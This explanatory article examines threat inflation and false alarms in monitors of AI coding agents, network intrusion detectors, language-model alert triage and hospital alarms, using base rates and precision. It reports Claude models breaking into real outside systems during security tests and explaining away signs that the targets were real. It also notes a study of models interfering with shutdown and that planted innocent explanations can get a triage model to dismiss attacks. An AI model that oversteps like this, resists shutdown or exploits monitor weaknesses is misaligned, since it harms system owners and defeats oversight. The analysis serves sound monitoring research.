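# Threat inflation in AI monitors, anomaly detectors and safety classifiers

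## What is threat inflation, and how does it differ from a false alarm?

Threat inflation is the reporting of a threat as more likely, more serious or more intentional than the evidence supports. A monitor is any person or system that watches activity and reports suspected threats, such as a customs officer or the software that now watches AI systems. People have long worried that a monitor will tend to find threats if it is useful only when there are threats to find. The evidence on whether AI monitors do this is easy to misread, because a monitor can raise many false alarms without exaggerating.

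Three kinds of AI monitor matter most here. The first is a language model that reads the log of an AI agent, which is a model that acts on a computer through commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reads the user's messages and the coding agent's commands, and decides whether to block a risky command before it runs. The second kind is the anomaly detector on a computer network, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, such as an accounts department's computer sending forty gigabytes abroad at three in the morning. A flag shows only that the traffic is unusual, so somebody still has to justify the conclusion that it is hostile. The third kind is the safety classifier, which screens requests to a chatbot, such as requests for help writing malware, before the chatbot answers.

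The term comes from the study of foreign policy. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, applied it to the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, defined it as an attempt by elites to make a threat seem larger and more pressing than "a disinterested analysis would justify". They concede that many scholars find the definition imperfect. One difficulty is that nobody may know at the time what a disinterested analysis would conclude. Monitors are easier to study in this respect because, unlike a government deciding once whether to invade Iraq, a monitor may judge thousands of similar cases a day, and researchers can count how they turned out. For monitors, the definition has to drop the word "attempt", since software can inflate a threat without anyone intending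 it to.

### The vocabulary, from 1,000 cases

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 sessions of an agent's work, 10 of which are real threats. Flagging a session means raising an alarm on it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless cases | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all watched cases that are real threats, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the monitor flags, here 9 in 10. The one it doesn't flag is a miss. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 50 in 990, or about 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats, here 9 in 59, or about 15%.

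People often confuse the last two. This monitor correctly passes 95% of harmless cases, yet 85% of its flags are false. Both figures are accurate, so a vendor can cite the first and a critic the second. Filling in the table also requires knowing the truth about all 1,000 cases. In practice, a reviewer, the person or system that decides whether a flagged case was a real threat, usually sees only the 59 flagged cases and so may never learn of the missed threat.

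Most flags are based on a score, which is the monitor's rating of how suspicious a case is. The monitor flags the case when the score passes a threshold. If the score is a probability, its calibration is how closely it matches the actual frequency of threats. In a well-calibrated monitor, about 20% of the cases scored 20% are real threats.

Two monitors could both produce the table above, and so have the same hit rate, false alarm rate and precision, even if one gave each of its 59 flagged cases a 15% chance of being a real threat and the other gave each an 80% chance. The first monitor's estimates imply about 9 real threats, which matches the table. The second monitor's estimates imply about 47, so only the second inflates the threat.

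Some scores are not probabilities. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used language models to search posts on X for signs that AI systems were scheming, that is, covertly pursuing goals at odds with those of their developers or users. Its monitor scores each post out of 9, and the score is intended only as a relative signal of what to investigate first. Readers will tend to treat it as a probability anyway, but nobody can call a 7 miscalibrated until someone has specified what share of posts scored 7 should be real cases.

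### Four complaints about one deleted file

A server is running out of disk space, and an engineer asks an AI coding agent to free some. The agent deletes several files, including the Linux log of who has logged in.

Clearing system logs is worth flagging because attackers do it to hide intrusions. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists this use and names hacking groups and malware that have done it. *Linux Logs Clearing Attempts* (Günal, 2020), a detection rule, raises an alarm when someone runs one of four deletion commands on the directory where Linux keeps its logs. The rule exempts two routine clean-ups and lists "Legitimate administration activities" as a known false positive. A similar rule, detection.fyi's *System Log File Deletion*, carries a warning that compression tools and maintenance scripts will also trigger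 it.

Suppose the company's reviewers have investigated many such deletions and found that about 5% were attempts to hide something. In this case, the agent was only making room. An engineer might complain of "over-flagging" in any of four situations that have little in common.

In the simplest case of a false alarm without threat inflation, the monitor reports a 5% chance that a log deletion is tampering, and the deletion turns out to be one of the other 95%. Deletions that hide a break-in are much rarer than deletions that free disk space, so even a good monitor will be wrong about most of the log deletions it flags. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. To look for more, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public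 web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, found the same four incidents again, and found nothing else as severe. Fewer than one flag in a million led to an incident of that severity, but the first pass had not exaggerated the threat, because it reported only signs of internet access, which is a much weaker claim than a break-in.

A false alarm can also result from a low threshold that the operator chose deliberately. A lost login record can be impossible to recover, and a reviewer needs only a minute to read the transcript, so the operator has the monitor flag every deletion that scores above 2%. A 50% threshold would not have flagged this deletion. The right threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with the effort of a check. Anthropic designed the monitor for its coding agent to work this way. Its first stage is told to "err on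 the side of blocking", and it blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second look at the blocked actions reduces that to 0.4%, but raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Shaffer Shane and colleagues likewise told the model that did their first screening, "When in doubt, rate it higher."

The problem is different if the monitor puts the chance of tampering at 70%. Reviewers know that about 5% of such deletions are tampering, and nothing in the transcript sets this one apart. The score is too high, and it would still be too high if the operator raised the threshold or if this deletion turned out to be an attack. Shaffer Shane and colleagues saw what they call "score inflation" in early versions of their second, stricter stage. They responded by instructing the model to be conservative and to choose the lower score when torn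 between two. This lowers the scores but may not make them accurate. They checked the model against two expert reviewers on 52 posts. Its agreement with the experts' joint verdict was 0.77, on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the experts themselves. The model's verdicts were therefore close to the experts', but neither the model nor the experts could establish from a screenshot whether the events behind the posts were what they seemed.

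Finally, the monitor may correctly report the deletion but wrongly attribute it to hostile intent. It reports that the agent "destroyed the login record to conceal its activity", when the agent had done nothing that needed concealing and had overeagerly deleted the file because it was one of the largest on the disk.

### Why only two of the four are inflation

Threat inflation is a gap between what a monitor reports and what the evidence supports. When threats are rare or the threshold is low, a monitor raises many false alarms even if its estimates are accurate, as the 5% estimate was. Of the four cases, only the 70% score and the story of a cover-up count as threat inflation in the strict sense, because both are false.

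A monitor can therefore inflate a threat without raising a false alarm, so a count of false alarms cannot show inflation. In the cover-up example, the flag was correct if the monitor's job is to catch any destructive act that the user did not ask for, because the engineer wanted disk space and lost the login record. A reviewer would mark the flag as a hit, and the monitor's precision would look excellent even though the invented motive went into the files with it.

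The distinction is harder to apply when a monitor gives a flag with no score, as many do, because the flag's meaning then depends on what its readers have been told. Günal's rule has a "medium" rating and lists innocent explanations for the alarm, so the claim is fairly modest. The same alarm under the heading "intruder covering tracks" would be a much stronger claim based on the same evidence.

Later reporting can also inflate flags that did not originally overstate the threat. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts, of which 183,420 passed a deliberately loose first screen. Only 895 of those scored 5 or more out of 9 in the second stage. The researchers state in their methods section that posts passing the first screen are not necessarily genuine incidents, yet in their summary of findings they describe all 183,420 as transcripts reporting scheming-related behaviour.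 A loose screen is useful for finding possible incidents, but the number of posts that pass it is a poor measure of how many incidents occurred.

### Reading intent into an action

Intent needs separate treatment because an action alone rarely reveals it. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and any of them could explain the deleted login record. The agent may be overeager and delete anything large. It may have honestly mistaken a production server for a test machine. Someone may have planted instructions in a file the agent read, in which case the hostile intent is the attacker's. Or the agent may be misaligned and hiding evidence that it is pursuing its own goal. Blocking the command is right in every case, so a monitor that only blocks doesn't need to distinguish between them. But the people who deal with the aftermath need to know the cause to decide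 whether to reword an instruction, relabel a server, hunt for an intruder or take a model out of service.

Mundane explanations are common enough to take seriously. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and traces the problem to agents' limited information about how their commands affect the filesystem and insufficient control over those effects. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation of one such bug in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: the model tried to redefine the user's home directory as a temporary folder, and deleted the real one by mistake. The deletion would look like sabotage to someone who didn't know the cause.

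Researchers face the same problem when they interpret experiments. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims about what a model did need different evidence from claims about why it did it. Their example is a study in which models interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. Later work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly argues that research on AI scheming often attributes beliefs and desires to models without enough evidence.

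Reading an incident too charitably is as much a calibration failure as overstating the threat. In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. After rerunning the transcripts with altered evidence, the company instead concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that the targets were real. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. A monitor that always defaults to "honest mistake" would have made the same error.

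Language models do not necessarily share people's tendency to see hostile intent in ambiguous or harmless behaviour, which psychologists call hostile attribution bias, even though they are trained on human writing. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares how people and models explain the actions of an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of human participants mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, while Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google, did so in at most 1% of its answers. When the story included a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. The story concerns a person and not an AI agent, so it is weak evidence about monitors, but it suggests checking whether a monitor overreports malice when its instructions warn that the agent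 may be scheming, since that warning supplies a motive.

One partial remedy is to grade what the transcript can show and leave out motive. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded flagged sessions separately for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting the login record would score fairly high on the first scale and low on the second, and neither grade requires anyone to infer the agent's motive.

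### When a monitor needs threats

A monitor's usefulness depends on finding threats when people train, pay, fund or judge it by what it catches. A developer might reward a model in training for every planted attack it reports, without penalizing it for reporting harmless cases too. A security company might persuade a customer to renew its contract by listing the attacks it stopped. Under these arrangements, a year with no reported threats looks equally bad whether the monitor had nothing to catch or missed everything.

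This most directly rewards a low threshold. The monitor in the table could raise its catch from nine to ten by flagging all 1,000 cases, without misstating any probability. Inflation becomes useful when people act on the score or description attached to a flag. A reviewer with time for 20 of the 59 cases will open the ones marked 80% first, and a manager will remember a case described as a cover-up longer than one described as a disk clean-up. If nobody later compares the 80% with what happened, whoever exaggerated faces no consequences.

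An incentive to inflate threats does not prove that anyone has inflated them, and inflation can also occur without such an incentive. Some of the explanations that Thrall and Cramer survey involve the political or material interests of those who raise the alarm. Others require no self-interest. Leaders who cannot know a rival's intentions prepare for the worst, and ordinary mental shortcuts lead people to attribute another's conduct to character when circumstances would explain it. An AI monitor could likewise overstate threats because of how its instructions are worded, even if nobody benefits. Showing that a reward caused the inflation would require rewarding only some of a group of otherwise identical monitors for catching threats, then comparing all their scores on cases where the truth is known.

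## Why are most alarms false when attacks are rare?

If threats are rare enough, most of a monitor's alarms will be false even when nobody rewards it for finding threats. Judging whether a monitor inflates threats therefore requires knowing what share of an accurate monitor's flags would be false on the same cases. That share depends only on the base rate of threats and the accurate monitor's hit rate and false alarm rate.

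### From three rates to precision

As a share of all watched cases, a monitor's correct flags equal the base rate times the hit rate. Its false flags equal the share of harmless cases, which is 1 minus the base rate, times the false alarm rate. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

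This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. A developer can test how likely the monitor is to flag a threat, but the person reading a flag wants to know how likely the flagged case is to be a threat. The theorem converts the first probability into the second. For the monitor in the table of 1,000 sessions, it gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.05), or about 15%, which matches the count of 9 real threats among 59 flags.

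The theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged case is a real threat are the odds before the flag times the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate. In the table, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a flag multiplies them by about 18, which gives 9 to 50. The multiplier is a property of the monitor, but the starting odds depend on where it is used. A monitor with a multiplier of 100 would have a precision of about 90% where one case in twelve is a threat, and about 1% where one case in 10,000 is.

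### Axelsson's two intrusions a day

People tend to focus on how much an alarm raises the odds of an attack and forget how low the odds were to begin with, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson admits surprised him too.

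He then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who also has other duties. Its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records of user and program activity a day. Axelsson supposed that intruders would make two attempts a day. He estimated, from an earlier study of the traces that break-ins leave, that each attempt would show up in ten records. He grouped the day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of which are intrusions.

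If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, the officer gets two real alarms and one false alarm a day, so precision is about 67%. Lowering the hit rate to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. But if the detector still catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day, and precision drops to 2%.

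This is why Axelsson considers the false alarm rate the limiting factor. The hit rate applies to only two events a day, so improving it can add at most two correct alarms. The false alarm rate applies to the other 99,998 events, so a change of just 0.1 percentage points adds or removes about 100 false alarms a day. High overall accuracy doesn't show that a detector works, because one that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998% of events.

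Axelsson set a target of less than one false alarm per 100,000 events and compared it with published test results, using the most favorable figure wherever a study gave a range. The anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times the target. The best detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the target, but he left open whether they would do as well on real networks.

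### The assumptions behind the sum

The result depends on what counts as one case. If Axelsson's detector made one mistake per 100,000 records, rather than per 100,000 ten-record events, the officer would get about ten false alarms a day for the same two intrusions. Axelsson acknowledged that he had "skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records, and that an intruder posing as a legitimate user might leave traces in many more records.

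Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeats the exercise with packets, the small chunks of data that networks carry. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day takes in about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the organization would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. But analysts can instead investigate sessions, which group the packets of one connection, and Erbacher concedes that the problem is then less severe. With 100 packets to a session and the same error rate, the organization would need about 370 analysts per shift, still far more than an ordinary company employs.

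The assumed base rate is also open to question, and Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports real counts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre with thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. The centre's security team confirmed 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. In the last 578 days of the data, the centre also logged about 6,800 alerts a day about failed attempts. The assumed rate of two intrusions a day at a site with a couple of dozen users therefore looks far too high for successful attacks, and may be too low for attempts.

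The same data show that precision counted in alerts depends heavily on how noisy one intruder happens to be. Of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues linked to successful attacks in those 578 days, 1,101 came from a single break-in. The attacker found a database account without a password, took over the server and used it to scan and try to log in to other machines. A burst of 1,069 attempts at one kind of web login produced 1,069 of the alerts, while the thousands of connections used for guessing other passwords set off only seven. No alerts fired before or during the break-in itself, so a quieter attacker might have set off none at all.

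Axelsson's argument still holds. A different unit or base rate changes how low the false alarm rate has to be, but it has to be very low wherever harmless cases vastly outnumber threats.

### One bad transcript in 10,000

The same calculation applies to a monitor that reads transcripts of AI agents' work. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains real misbehaviour, and the monitor has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million transcripts, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is the share of those 10,094 flags that are correct, which is about 0.9%.

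| Situation | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Hit rate raised to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| False alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Original monitor, but one transcript in 100 is bad | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

To reach 50% precision, the number of false flags has to fall to 95, the same as the number of correct ones. That requires a false alarm rate of 95 in 999,900, or about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the original.

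The original monitor is useful even though over 99% of its flags are false. A flag raises the chance that a transcript is bad from 0.01% to 0.9%, and someone who reads only the flagged 1% of transcripts will find 95% of the misbehaviour. The monitor would be well calibrated if it gave each flag a 1% probability of being correct. If it gave 95% instead, perhaps because its developer had confused the hit rate with the precision, it would overstate the threat about a hundredfold.

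The one-in-10,000 figure is a guess, and people who run a monitor seldom know their base rate. If misbehaviour were ten times rarer, the original monitor's precision would be about 0.1%.

### How good test results hide the problem

Developers often test a monitor on roughly equal numbers of threats and harmless cases, because real threats are scarce and a test with only a few would give an imprecise estimate of the hit rate. On 500 bad and 500 harmless transcripts, the monitor above would raise 475 correct flags and 5 false ones, for a precision of 99%. Its precision is higher here only because a larger share of the transcripts are bad. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers report precision and hit rate when threats are rare, but warns that these too can mislead if the test data contain too many threats. Erbacher cites one set of test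 data in which 40% of the cases were positive.

The weakness of another popular measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is that it stays the same whether threats are common or rare. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen threat a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. The AUC also gives equal weight to false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, though in the example above only rates of about 0.01% or less give at least even odds that a flag is right.

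In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a program's raw bytes, on harmless software built with tools absent from its training data. Its AUC was high, at 0.958. But the network gave 18% of the harmless programs a score above 0.999, so any threshold strict enough to keep the false alarm rate at 1% or below let all the malware through.

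The term "false alarm rate" can be misleading. Erbacher found that some papers used it for the share of harmless cases flagged, some for the share of flags that are false, and some for the share of attacks missed. For the monitor of AI transcripts, these rates would be 1%, 99% and 5%.

Developers often discover the problem only when they try a detector on live data. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a malicious-command detector that raised far more false alarms than expected when its developers ran it on commands from many clients' computers. They attributed this to the base rate and advised against letting such a detector raise alerts without further filtering.

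*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experience at Uber with a monitor for AI agents. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, the monitor caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms. In use at Uber, it processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Analysts judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed there to be false and 34% to be real. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had set them off.

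The benchmark was too small to predict this. A monitor that makes no mistakes on 260 harmless tasks could still have a false alarm rate of about 1%, which would mean around 100 false alarms a day at 10,000 sessions a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

A precision of 34% is still high for a monitor of rare events. The real threats it found most often were passwords and other credentials exposed in employees' sessions. Li and colleagues note that such leaks are relatively common, while most other kinds of attack are extremely rare. The average is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an alert that an agent has been hijacked.

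One way around these problems is to measure how many attacks a monitor finds when it raises no more flags than people have time to check. Canale measures the share of attacks that a system finds before raising ten false alarms in a day. In his simulated company, a set of fixed rules found 73% of attacks if analysts could tolerate 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% if they could tolerate 100.

### What security teams see

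Many organizations have a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks and investigates alerts from its software. The most quoted figure about these centres, that 99% of their alarms are false, comes from *99% False Positives* by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), who surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven centres, most of them in Britain. They wanted to understand why analysts in earlier interviews were unconcerned about false positives, which researchers considered a serious problem.

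The 99% figure came from one lead analyst, who was describing the workload and complained that "we still have to look at them". Nobody had measured it. In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed, but estimates of the rate varied widely. One respondent reported that 1 in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes an AI system for sorting alerts, nevertheless cites the study as empirical evidence of false positive rates "approaching 99%", shortly before citing industry reports of 40–45%.

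The analysts interviewed used "false" for two kinds of alarm. Some alarms are wrong because nothing relevant to security happened. Many others are what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the software correctly detected what it was looking for but the cause was legitimate. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java on a machine whose owner needs that version for an old program. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the alarms behind the 99% were benign triggers, which would explain why analysts could complain about the volume of alarms without considering their tools faulty.

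Preventing wrong alarms requires a better detector, while ruling out alarms with harmless causes requires knowledge of the organization, such as a list of machines that need old software. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. One interviewee had a customer who sold "drop tables", apparently a kind of folding table. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the customer's database, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule matched the correct words but reported them as an attack.

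Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts that a supercomputing centre's network monitor raised in its last 578 days of data. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of the alerts, failed attempts for 27%, and correct alarms with harmless causes for at least 49%. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. The monitor's precision is therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as threats, but at least 27% if failed attempts count too.

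Many of the harmless causes were efforts to keep the centre secure. Outside firms hired to probe its defences set off 2.7 million alerts. Another 2.6 million alerts were about failures in the logging system rather than attacks. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system but had not documented.

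Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine. People who receive so many alarms may stop taking them seriously. The network alerts also could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks. These figures cover only network alerts at one research centre with an unusually open network, so the percentages may be quite different at a bank or a government agency.

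More recent field data cover workload better than precision. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a security operations centre received thousands of raw alerts a day, and hundreds still needed a person's attention after filtering and deduplication. An analyst took 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a single high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. In a sample of 596 alerts, over half had never occurred before, so analysts could not reuse an earlier verdict for those.

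### Can AI sort the alarms?

Security companies now use language models for triage, which means deciding which alerts to close and which to send to a person. A second look can help a lot because bad cases are much more common among flagged transcripts than in the original set. If a second monitor with the same error rates reread the 10,094 flagged transcripts in the example, and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would pass on about 90 bad transcripts and 100 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 47%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a harmless transcript that looks suspicious to one monitor is likely to look suspicious to another.

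Canale found a much smaller gain in his simulated company, which he modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. A language model removed 90% of the false positives but also discarded 31–44% of the attacks. If those rates held for the flagged transcripts, about 1,000 false flags and between 53 and 66 correct ones would remain, so precision would rise only to 5% or 6%. Attackers could also get the model to discard more attacks by planting innocent explanations in the text it reads.

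Restricting which alerts the model could close helped. In Canale's preferred design, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close others only when it is highly confident. With Google's Gemini 4, this system found 61% of attacks at about six false alarms a day, but it found only 17% of attacks of kinds that Canale had kept out of the tuning. Simulation also makes such systems look better than they are, because every simulated machine keeps full logs. On a real log of logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems only once found the activity of staged attackers while staying within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

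In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) also found that language models were too ready to dismiss threats. They replayed recorded activity from a company network and had a language model investigate 1,247 alerts in five different ways. Each method missed at least 40% of the alerts that came from attacks. One cause was that the model treated an empty search as evidence that there was no attack. When its searches returned no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking the model to review its own verdict made the results worse. One version of this review corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79.

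A design by Tsegai and colleagues, in which separate agents argue against a verdict and judge it, missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, but attacks made up 18% of the alerts in the test. The published scores imply about 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts, a rate of 1.2%. If only one alert in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would mean that fewer than 1% of the alerts it flagged were attacks. The sample was also unusually easy to sort, because two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Without any AI, an analyst who escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms.

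Evidence from working security teams is harder to find. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that "algorithmic progress has outpaced operational validation". *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) is typical. Only one of its datasets comes from a working company network, and the rest come from simulations.

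One exception is *REFINE* (2026), a system from the Chinese technology company Baidu, whose developers tested it on four kinds of alert from a real security operations centre. They let it close more false positives automatically only if it missed no high-risk alert in the tuning data, and it met that condition for all four kinds. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will catch attacks outside the tuning data. If those data contained 50 real threats, the system could catch all of them and still have a true miss rate of about 6%.

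Others would rather prevent false alarms than sort them afterwards. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on writing better detection rules, repeats an earlier criticism that machine-learning filters are "end of pipe" solutions, which accept a large number of alerts and then try to filter them. A more specific rule lowers the false alarm rate, but it may also miss variants of an attack that a looser rule would have caught.

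## Do frequent false alarms make people miss real ones?

A monitor can still be useful when 99% of its flags are false, as long as people keep checking them, but the false alarms may lead people to stop. People with alarm fatigue respond more slowly or weakly to alarms because many earlier ones proved false or unimportant. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range.

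The idea that false alarms endanger patients assumes that most alarms are false, that staff who hear them respond more slowly or less often, and that patients suffer as a result. Researchers have counted false alarms thoroughly and timed staff responses in a few hospitals. The evidence of harm consists mostly of reports on individual deaths.

### An alarm every eight minutes

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every bedside-monitor alarm in the five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco's medical centre during the 31 days of March 2013. The units had 77 beds, and the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each bed, or about one every eight minutes.

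Four nurses with doctorates then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of heart-rhythm problem against the patients' other signals. For example, they counted an alarm for a stopped heart as false if the pressure in the patient's arteries held steady. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false. The monitor's software often caused these false alarms. It missed heartbeats that were faint in the signal from one pair of electrodes, even when another pair showed them clearly, and it mistook the rhythm of some pacemakers for a dangerous one. In such cases the monitor already had the data needed to rule out the alarm.

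The 88.8% figure covers only those six kinds of alarm, at one hospital with one make of monitor, so it is not the share of all 2.5 million alarms that were false. Among those six kinds, the share that needed no treatment was even higher, because some correct alarms were for episodes too short to treat. This was true of 93% of the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, which leaves about a dozen that needed a response.

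Medical researchers often count "actionable" alarms, those that require a response, which gives much lower figures than counting all true alarms. Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia found that 50 of 11,745 alarms, or about 0.4%, were actionable, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Security analysts similarly distinguish alarms that are wrong from those that are correct but harmless.

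### The sepsis model, before and after its revision

Hospitals also use software that predicts illness from medical records. One such illness is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis is a leading cause of death among American hospital patients, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

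*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. It raised alerts on 18% of patients and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions. It flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis, so an alert only about doubled the odds that a patient had it.

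Alarm fatigue cannot explain the two-thirds of cases that the model missed, because there was no alert for anyone to ignore. The model also raised many false alarms, so a monitor that alerts often does not necessarily catch most real cases.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a real case of sepsis. One of the study's authors said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model's performance also varied by hospital. Across outside tests, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation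 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

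That is a real improvement, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. The workload is heavier when staff want to know which patients will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one such patient. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the number of alerts substantially, but precision stays low.

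The same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss or flag far more patients than it expected.

The alerts may also have led to some of the sepsis diagnoses that counted as correct predictions. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the model look more accurate than it is. They think the effect was small because recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, and because the old version had already been sending alerts. They did not test whether the new alerts saved lives.

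### Do staff respond more slowly?

The most quoted evidence on how people respond to alarms comes from prescription warnings. When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact badly, hospital software displays a warning, which the doctor can override. At one hospital, clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 such warnings, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In other studies from the past 20 years, the override rate ranged from 58% to 96%.

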